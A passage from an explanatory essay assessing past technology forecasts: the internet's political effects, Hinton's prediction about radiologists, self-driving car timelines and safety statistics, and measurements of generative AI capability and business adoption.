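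The effect can even change within one country. In Italy, broadband at first drew people from politics to entertainment, and fewer of them voted. From about 2008, as social media grew, broadband helped the populist Five Star Movement rise. Someone who had known exactly how many Italians would have broadband each year could still have been wrong about its political effect, because the number of users doesn't determine what they read or which parties learn to reach them.

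### Whether the effect is only slow, or depends on institutions

Optimists can answer that such change takes time. Wired's *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* (2016) describes Barlow as arguing that the internet's history has a long arc that bends towards independence. In 1996 he had predicted that the guard posts would work for only "a small time". His later forecast, like Amara's law, has no date, so no amount of censorship could refute it.

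Recent measures of democracy have mostly moved against the forecast. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, scores countries with the help of thousands of experts. Its *Democracy Report 2025* counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, with 72% of the world's people living in autocracies. That share would be about 54% if V-Dem still counted India, which has almost a fifth of the world's population, as a democracy. Freedom House, an American organisation that campaigns for democracy, reported in *Freedom on the Net 2025* that internet freedom had declined for the fifteenth year in a row, with China among the least free countries.

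These trends are weak evidence that the internet damaged democracy, because wars, coups and a financial crisis happened in the same years, and democracy might have declined even more without the internet. The trends are fairly good evidence against Barlow's forecast, because governments became better at controlling the internet as more people adopted it, and he expected the opposite.

The claim that the effect depends on institutions has much better support. Guriev and colleagues found a loss of confidence only where governments left the internet uncensored. They also cite research showing that faster internet helped end one coalition's 40-year monopoly on power in Malaysia. Malaysia's elections were unfair, but the opposition could win them, so voters who learned about corruption had some way to act on it.

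However, accepting this defence means giving up most of the original forecast. Barlow and Clinton said the internet would overcome governments that didn't allow free information and real elections, not that it would help people whose governments already did. If the effect depends on an uncensored internet, the forecast fails in the countries where it would have mattered most.

The narrower version of the forecast can still explain much of what happened in Nepal. In September 2025, the government blocked 26 social media platforms. Huge protests led by young people, who were also angry about corruption, brought down the prime minister within a week. Protesters debated his replacement on Discord, a chat service that gamers use, and the former chief justice they favoured became interim prime minister. Nepal already had competing parties and regular elections, and its government tried to impose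 the block in one day, whereas China had developed its internet controls over decades.

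## Radiology and the forecast that its doctors would soon be unnecessary

Barlow and Clinton predicted what the internet would do to governments. Geoffrey Hinton made a forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. His forecast looked easier to get right than theirs, because it concerned one profession and a skill he understood very well. Hinton is a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI.

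In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "just completely obvious" that deep learning, which trains neural networks on large numbers of examples, would do better than radiologists within five years. He added, "It might be ten years", according to the transcription in *Is the Singularity Near*. This set the deadline at 2021 or 2026, though many retellings leave out the later date. Hinton repeated both estimates in an interview for *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017).

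The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and found Hinton's argument compelling at the time. He separates Hinton's prediction that software would read images better than people from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice makes sense only if reading images is nearly the whole job and hospitals will use the software soon after it works.

Hinton revised the forecast in an email to Lohr, reported in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025). He said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected that within a few years, AI and radiologists would interpret most medical images together.

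### Radiologists ten years later

The United States has more radiologists than it did in 2016. The number enrolled to treat patients under Medicare, the government insurance programme for older people, rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). Another count, in Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*, gives 38,306 in 2022, up 12% since 2010. The population also grew, so the number per 100,000 Americans rose only from 11.1 to 11.5.

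Hospitals offered 1,239 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2026, up from 1,129 in 2022, and filled 98% of them, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2026). Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

By the end of 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,430 medical devices that use AI, 1,094 of them for radiology (AuntMinnie, *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*). Clearance allows a company to market a device, but doesn't show that hospitals use it or that patients benefit. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers could link only 34 of 1,357 cleared devices to a registered prospective trial, which recruits patients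 first and then follows what happens to them. For radiology devices the share was 0.3%.

The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, is a popular example of AI and radiologists increasing together. Lohr reported that its radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400, which implies about 260 in 2016. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Mayo Clinic radiology leads in AI use* also gives a figure of over 400 radiologists and says the department uses "hundreds" of AI models. Lohr reported more than 250 models across the whole clinic, with radiology and cardiology as the biggest users, although Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) places them "primarily in radiology". Mayo shows that a hospital can use AI heavily and still hire radiologists, but it isn't typical, because its radiology staff grew at several times the national rate.

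Radiologists train for five or six years, so if programmes had followed Hinton's advice and stopped admitting people in 2017, the country would now be missing at least four years of new radiologists, or more than 4,000 people. Some students did take his warning seriously. Robert Wachter writes in *Premature Autopsy* that graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of radiology training posts in 2020, because many thought the career too risky. The number choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled by 2024.

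### Reading scans is only part of the job

Automating image interpretation would remove part of a radiologist's work. To replace the radiologist, a hospital would also have to automate the other tasks it still needs done or give them to somebody else. These include checking which scan a patient needs, supervising the scanning, explaining results to other doctors and teaching. Deena Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images.

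A simple formula shows why that share matters:

radiologists needed = 100 × (1 − s × r) × (1 + g)

In the formula, 100 is the starting number of radiologists, s is the share of their time spent reading scans, r is the fraction of reading time that AI saves, and g is the growth in the number of scans. The formula assumes that radiologists' other work grows at the same rate as the number of scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiology case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so the last column uses that figure.

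| Share of time spent reading | Reading time saved | Needed for the same number of scans | Needed for 25% more scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | Half | 82 | 103 |
| 36% | All | 64 | 80 |
| 90% | Half | 55 | 69 |
| 90% | All | 10 | 13 |

In the first row, AI halves the time it takes to read a scan, and the hospital still needs slightly more radiologists. The result is very different for a radiologist who mostly reads scans. A commenter on Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and rarely speak to patients, so the 36% figure from 2012 may be too low for the profession today. The work of these remote radiologists is much closer to the job Hinton described.

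Faster reading can cause some of the growth in scans. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose within a year by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans, which build a detailed picture from many X-rays. Across the United States, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa writes that no radiologists lost their jobs. Doctors who could get a result in a day or two, instead of three or more, ordered scans they would previously have skipped. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when greater efficiency increases demand by more than it saves. Scanners also became faster in those years, so digital images don't account for all of the growth. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage have added to demand since then.

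### Good test results, disappointing hospital results

Hinton's forecast soon proved right for some individual findings. In 2017, a year after he made it, researchers released CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most radiology products still detect only one finding in one type of image. Wachter describes a radiologist who watched a demonstration of software for arm fractures. It found a break in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away, because its makers hadn't trained it on the other bone. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans. Models trained on many tasks at once may remove this limit.

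Accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points when researchers test a tool on scans from other hospitals, according to Mousa. Hospitals use different scanners and record diagnoses differently, and developers often train on clear images with undisputed diagnoses. Of the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

A tool can be as accurate in a hospital as it was in testing and still be less useful there, because a smaller share of the patients are ill. Suppose software correctly flags 90% of people with a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of people without it (its specificity). In a test set of 1,000 scans where half the patients are ill, it flags 450 ill people and 50 healthy ones, so 90% of its alarms are right. In a hospital where 20 patients in 1,000 are ill, it flags 18 ill people and 98 healthy ones,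 so only 16% of its alarms are right, and a doctor has to check all 116.

Hospitals have had similar trouble with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor studied such tools and found they often failed in real use.

Software for reading mammograms (X-rays of the breast) has a longer record. In trials in the 1990s, radiologists who used it were more accurate than radiologists working alone. The FDA approved it in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare paid doctors $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with it. The payment must have helped adoption, and by 2010 radiologists were using the software for about 74% of American mammograms.

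The software did little for patients. Researchers examined 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that introduced the software, doctors took 20% more biopsies (tissue samples for testing) but found no more cancer. A 2004 experiment that Mousa describes suggests one reason. Specialists who saw the software's prompts found barely half the cancers, while a separate group who read the same films without prompts found 68%. The difference was largest for cancers the software had missed, so many doctors seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as a sign that the film was clear. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

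### Liability and payment

Removing the radiologist would prevent that kind of over-reliance, but American rules make it difficult. Medicare pays for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation, and so does Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The FDA also sets a much higher standard for software that works alone. Its makers must show that it will reject any scan that is blurry, comes from an unusual scanner or is of a kind it is not equipped to read. If they retrain an approved model, they need a new approval.

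Malpractice insurers are cautious too, and many contracts exclude diagnoses that software makes by itself. Gans points out that there is good reason for this caution, because a faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anyone notices, while a careless doctor harms one at a time.

A company can avoid these obstacles by accepting the risk itself. IDx-DR examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, and the FDA allows it to work without a doctor. It is only for adults who have not already been diagnosed with this damage, and it refers patients to a specialist if the photographs are poor. If a clinic follows the instructions and the software makes a mistake, the manufacturer pays the damages. Most radiology products have a broader purpose, so their makers would take on a much larger and less predictable risk if they did the same.

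Some hospital managers think the rules are now the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes his claim but notes that health system leaders cite cost savings and better breast screening results. The strongest screening results come from Sweden, where a radiologist still read every scan.

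### The Swedish breast-screening trial

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial as the first randomised trial to put AI into a working mammography programme. The researchers randomly assigned women in Sweden's public screening programme to one of two methods. Under the standard method, two radiologists read each mammogram. Under the other, AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the software's advice.

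The first analysis covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.1. The two groups called back 2.2% and 2.0% of women, respectively, for further tests, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both. The difference in cancers found narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, so at that stage the trial showed only that AI had not made detection worse.

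Later results were stronger. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%, while radiologists did 44% less reading.

Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors discover between screenings. This number should fall if AI is catching dangerous tumours earlier. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had designed this comparison to check that AI was no worse, so it is only weak evidence that AI was better. The panel thought the extra detections were probably a real benefit, because most of the tumours were small and invasive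 and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

The trial's method removed most of the second readings, which saved radiologists nearly 37,000 readings, by Wachter's account. It could never save more than half of all readings, because one person still read every mammogram. In the United States, only one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the same method would save far less there.

Better software may not make it safe to remove the remaining human reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in Sweden with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening.

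### Doctors who use chatbots on their own initiative

A hospital that wants radiology software has to buy it, test it on its own scans and connect it to its records. But a doctor can ask a general chatbot about a puzzling patient right away, much as office workers have started using chatbots without waiting for their employers. According to Wachter, radiology software also clearly needs FDA approval, but the legal position is vaguer for software that suggests diagnoses.

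Doctors may benefit little from access to a chatbot. New Savanna's *It will be interesting to see how AI affects medical practice* (2024) quotes a New York Times report on an experiment in which 50 doctors diagnosed conditions from written case reports. Those who could use ChatGPT did only slightly better than those who couldn't. ChatGPT alone averaged 90% and scored higher than both groups, so the doctors with access evidently didn't make full use of its answers. The experiment was small, and the model is now old. Someone had also already examined the patients and written down the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's work.

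Surveys of doctors' use of AI give very different answers, partly because "use" covers activities with very different risks. Software can transcribe a conversation with a patient and draft the notes, offer a second opinion after the doctor has formed her own, or suggest the initial diagnosis. If 60 of 100 doctors use AI for notes, 30 for second opinions and 10 for diagnosis, a survey could accurately report that 10% of them use AI or that at least 60% do, depending on the question, and neither figure would measure how much they use it.

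Surveys of radiology have the same problem. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and a 2025 survey in which only 19% of those who had begun testing or using it in radiology reported a high degree of success. The two results are compatible because the first measures use and the second measures success. Some radiologists may not even know whether they use AI. Francis Baffour of the Mayo Clinic told Lohr that scanner manufacturers use AI to speed up imaging and clean up the pictures, so a radiologist who has never opened an AI program may still look at AI-processed images all day.

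## Self-driving cars and the cost of rare errors

A radiologist can check the software's findings before anyone treats the patient, but a driverless taxi has to brake or steer within a second or two, with nobody at the wheel to correct it. Even so, for much of the 2010s, carmakers and technology companies forecast that such cars would soon be common.

### What the companies promised

| Date | Forecast | What had happened by the deadline |
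|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | In 2017 some Phoenix residents could ride in Google's cars, with an employee at the wheel |
| August 2013 | Nissan: several self-driving models on sale by 2020 | Nissan sold a car that steered itself on Japanese motorways while the driver watched the road |
| August 2016 | Ford: a mass-produced robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | Ford had no such car, and its self-driving partner closed in 2022 |
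| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years, and almost no private cars in big American cities by 2025 | Neither happened, and Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
| November 2017 | General Motors (GM): a large driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019 | GM's subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022, in San Francisco only |
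| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla: over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | There were none |

Some analysts made bolder forecasts than the companies developing self-driving cars. In 2017 the think tank RethinkX forecast that by 2030, fleets of self-driving electric cars would provide 95% of the miles Americans travel by car. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, is the largest American robotaxi company. Its cars covered about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounted for roughly one mile in 15,000 during those three months.

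Some sceptics also made poor predictions. In October 2022, Bloomberg Businessweek ran an article headlined "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere", shortly before Waymo's fastest growth. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was more accurate. In January 2018 he predicted that driverless taxis would not be running in ten big American cities before 2025, and Waymo reached ten in 2026.

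### Why a good demonstration proves so little

In 1995, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. This was remarkable for the time, but a driverless taxi would be useless if a person had to steer for 2% of every journey.

The last few per cent are hard because they contain so many different problems. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles. The car will meet an unusual situation about every 1,000 miles. A test car that drives 10,000 miles will meet about ten kinds, and its engineers will learn nothing about the rest. If they solve half of the 10,000, the car will still meet an unsolved one about every 2,000 miles.

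Even a known problem can be difficult to fix. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 partly because its cars had tried to drive through construction sites, and recalled 3,800 vehicles in June. It returned to the freeways in July. Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into another construction zone on 5 November. The next day, one tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt in the construction zones, but California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere else. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs, a professor at the University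 of San Francisco, said that an automated car can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context".

Small error rates also add up over a long task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
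| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If each step fails a tenth as often, a system can complete a task ten times as long with the same chance of success. A system can therefore look almost perfect in a ten-step demonstration and still be far from ready for a task of a thousand steps.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody can repair them. A confused car can often stop and wait for help, so real journeys go better than those in the table. But errors can also happen together. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights failed across the city, and so many Waymo cars requested guidance at once that some blocked junctions and the company had to suspend its service.

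### How many miles it takes to prove that a car is safe

The standard for serious errors is far stricter than 99.99%. In 2013, the United States had one road death for every 92 million miles driven. Waymo estimates that a person drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime, so that rate equals one death in more than 100 lifetimes of driving.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they matched this record. Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, testers need a run so long that a car with rate F would have had only a 5% chance of completing it:

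(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − F) is very close to −F when F is tiny. For the American death rate, F is 0.0000000109 per mile, so n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

That is the minimum, since it assumes nobody dies during the test. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles by the same method. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would cover in about 400 years. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same method requires only about 4 million miles without an injury. A company can therefore collect good evidence on injuries long before it has any on deaths.

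Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the minimum, but this doesn't complete the test. The no-failure formula doesn't apply because people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco. The miles also come from several years of changing software, so the oldest are weak evidence about the current version. According to Clubic, Waymo still doesn't have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

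### Waymo, city by city

In 2009, Google started the self-driving car project that became Waymo. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Its weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, doubling about every five months. eWeek suggested that at this rate Waymo could reach a million weekly rides by early 2026. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) reported just over 400,000 in six metropolitan areas. By September the figure was over 500,000, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), so the latest doubling took about 17 months.

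In December 2025, Waymo (2025) said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. It will probably miss that target, because FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting site, estimated in November that the true figure was between 550,000 and 700,000, and the loss of the freeways will make it harder to reach.

Waymo has kept adding cities and cars. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). By the end of October it had 15 (Infobae, *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo*, 2026). Its recall filings list 3,871 vehicles in June and 4,488 in November. The November figure is less than 0.5% of the million robotaxis Musk had promised for 2020.

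Waymo supplied most of these ride totals, but California's regulator publishes separate data. Hubbard (2026) used the data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* to calculate that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Over the whole quarter, rides fell 3% from the previous quarter, while miles driven rose 18%. The cars had no passenger for 47.9% of their miles, perhaps partly because the fleet had grown faster than demand.

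Waymo doesn't seem to be profitable yet. The division of Google's parent company that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million between July and September, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Other businesses contribute to both figures, so Waymo's own loss is unknown.

### Cruise, Tesla and China

Cruise, Waymo's main American rival, did not survive one bad accident and its aftermath. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but the software hadn't detected that she was underneath. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's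 robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Tesla is trying to build a car that can drive almost anywhere using cameras, without the detailed maps and laser sensors that Waymo uses. This is closer to what people expected in the 2010s. Tesla began a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat to intervene. In July, Musk forecast that the taxis would probably reach half the American population by the end of the year. By then, they were operating in Austin and the San Francisco area, where they still had drivers. Tesla gave its first public rides in Austin without an employee in the car in January 2026.

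Chinese robotaxi services have grown to a similar size to Waymo's. The technology company Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, the level Waymo had reached that spring. Chinese companies publish much less crash data, so it is hard to compare their safety with Waymo's. But Baidu's growth makes it less likely that only one very rich American company can run robotaxis at this scale.

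### Who has measured the safety record

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Its July 2026 study covered about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo also had 81% fewer crashes that caused injuries.

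ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* explains that people report only about half of their crashes to the police, while robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped underside. The researchers therefore estimated which robotaxi crashes a human driver would have reported, and kept only 22% of 736 incidents across all companies. Waymo's rate is based on 64 crashes. If the researchers had wrongly excluded another 64, the true rate would be about 2.6, still well below the human one. They couldn't calculate a rate for Cruise, because only Waymo had provided its mileage.

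Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's own analysis is larger and more favourable. Waymo calculates that over the 271 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The second reduction amounts to 55 crashes, from an expected 58 to about three. Waymo increases the human injury figures to allow for unreported crashes, but without that correction the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters.

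Critics object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the advantage may come from automatic emergency braking, which an ordinary new car also has. Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, argues that company-wide averages can distract from unusual failures, according to Infobae. Both objections are fair, but neither is enough to explain a difference this large. The figures do leave out freeways, where the construction-zone incidents happened. Waymo itself also points out that it almost never snows in the cities it compared, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*.

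### Ten years late, or a different product

The forecasters can claim to have been right in substance. GM promised that driverless taxis would be running in big cities in 2019, and by 2026 people in 15 American cities could hail one from another company. On this view, GM's forecast was about seven years too early and wrong about which company would succeed.

The other view is that Waymo has delivered less than was originally promised. Its cars drive only in areas it has mapped, mostly in mild climates, and can get help from people. In California, remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times between July and September, or about four times per 100 rides and 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter.

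Waymo's remote staff are clearly not driving its cars in secret, so the need for remote help is a weaker objection than it seems. If each stop for help took five minutes, the work would come to about 150 hours a day, or fewer than 20 full shifts, for a service giving 44,000 rides a day in the state. Waymo needs many more staff than this average when a city loses its traffic lights. The need for mapping isn't a decisive objection either, because maps are a complementary investment, as filling stations and repair shops were for earlier cars.

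The restriction to favourable places matters more because the forecasts of wider change depend on removing it. Few people in a big city will give up a car for a taxi that can't use the freeway or run in snow. Denver's winters will be a useful test. For now, forecasts of a driverless taxi service look several years too early, while those of a self-driving car in every garage, or of cities without private cars, are still unfulfilled and could be wrong.

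### People learn to drive in hours

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-driving cars took two decades to develop because safety limited how fast companies could expand each round of testing. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. If a person can learn that quickly, the delay reflects how much data current methods need, and a system that learned more efficiently could avoid most of the delay.

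This is a good argument against treating twenty years as a natural limit. The comparison slightly favors people, because a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move and what a police officer's gestures mean. But a system trained on a broad range of data might start with similar knowledge, so the argument still holds.

However, learning to drive is different from proving that the driver is safe. If regulators wanted road tests alone to establish a car's death rate, a car that had learned to drive in ten hours would still need the same 275 million miles. Nobody requires this of teenagers, even though they crash a lot, partly because one bad learner endangers only the people near one car, while a flaw in Waymo's software is in more than 4,000 cars at once. Regulators can accept weaker proof, such as injury rates or simulations, and they already have. California let Waymo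 carry passengers long before its cars had driven 275 million miles.

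## Generative AI at work since 2022

Generative AI, software that produces text, pictures or computer code on request, can spread while it still makes mistakes, because an office worker can read a chatbot's draft and discard it. A driverless taxi, by contrast, has to be right nearly every time. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made the technology famous, in November 2022, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later.

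### What the models can do

METR, a research organisation, measures the capability of AI models by the length of task they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested that month, it gives only "at least 16 hours", and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

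A model that succeeds half the time isn't dependable. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that the model can complete at a given success rate. On METR's earlier set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon was more than two hours at 50% success but only about 25 minutes at 80%.

Scores in mathematics have risen even more steeply. The hardest section of FrontierMath, a benchmark published by the research organisation Epoch AI, is Tier 4, which contains research-level problems. QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later. In between, Epoch corrected the problems and cut their number from 50 to 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't plausibly explain such a large difference.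 Epoch has declared the tier saturated because scores are now too close to perfect to distinguish better models.

### What the Census Bureau counts

The US Census Bureau surveys 1.2 million businesses, about 200,000 of them every two weeks. From September 2023 it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". An accountant who used ChatGPT only to draft emails could honestly answer no. In November 2025 the bureau changed the question to cover "any of its business functions".

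The new wording raised measured adoption considerably. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that adoption grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rate of about 9.6% on the old question. The first reading on the new question, in November, was 17.3%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Between the two series, the rate rose by 159% for manufacturers but only 47% for professional services, perhaps because manufacturers had taken "producing goods" in the old question literally.

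On the broader question, adoption reached about 22% in July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged six surveys up to October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 23% of firms with fewer than 20. Adoption also varied by industry. In May, the rate was about 40% for information businesses, such as software and publishing, and 14% for retailers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

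The bureau changed the wording again on 19 October, after Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence", which the form explains was formerly known as AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that 24.2% of businesses answered yes in the next survey, slightly fewer than before, while "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Among businesses that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. The small fall in the overall share answering yes is therefore poor evidence that firms are giving up AI. Nobody has established whether the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers.

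Firms have become fairly good at predicting their own use of AI. According to TechInformed, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper compared what businesses expected with what they reported six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% later reported using it.

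AI adoption in rich countries as a group looks similar to that in the United States. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that 20% of firms with at least ten employees and 52% of those with at least 250 used AI in 2025, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). Among people aged 16 to 24, 68% used generative AI, compared with 14% of those aged 55 to 74. In the older group, 43% saw no need for it, while only 12% said they lacked the skills.

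### Why the estimates range so widely

Surveys of workers give much higher figures than the Census Bureau does. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a regular survey of American adults. In November 2025, 41% of workers said they used generative AI at work, up from 31% a year earlier, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper article that also promotes an AI course, cites a May 2026 Gallup poll in which 52% of American employees said they used AI at work.

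Executives report even higher figures. Allen reports that in a November 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, firms employing 78% of the workforce used AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries by McKinsey, a consulting firm, in May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. Over a third of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

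Ramp, an American company that handles business spending, measures AI adoption from payment records rather than surveys. In September 2026, 55.9% of the businesses in its data paid for an AI product. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but the data cover only Ramp's customers, which could overstate adoption. Counting payments could also understate it, because this method misses free tools and AI features inside other software.

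Much of the variation comes from what each survey counts. Suppose an economy has ten firms, nine with 10 workers each and one with 210. The large firm and one small firm use AI, half the workers in those two firms use it themselves, and a third of those use it every day. Four surveyors could then correctly report four different rates:

- 20% of firms use AI
- 73% of workers have an employer that uses AI
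- 37% of workers use AI
- 12% of workers use AI every day

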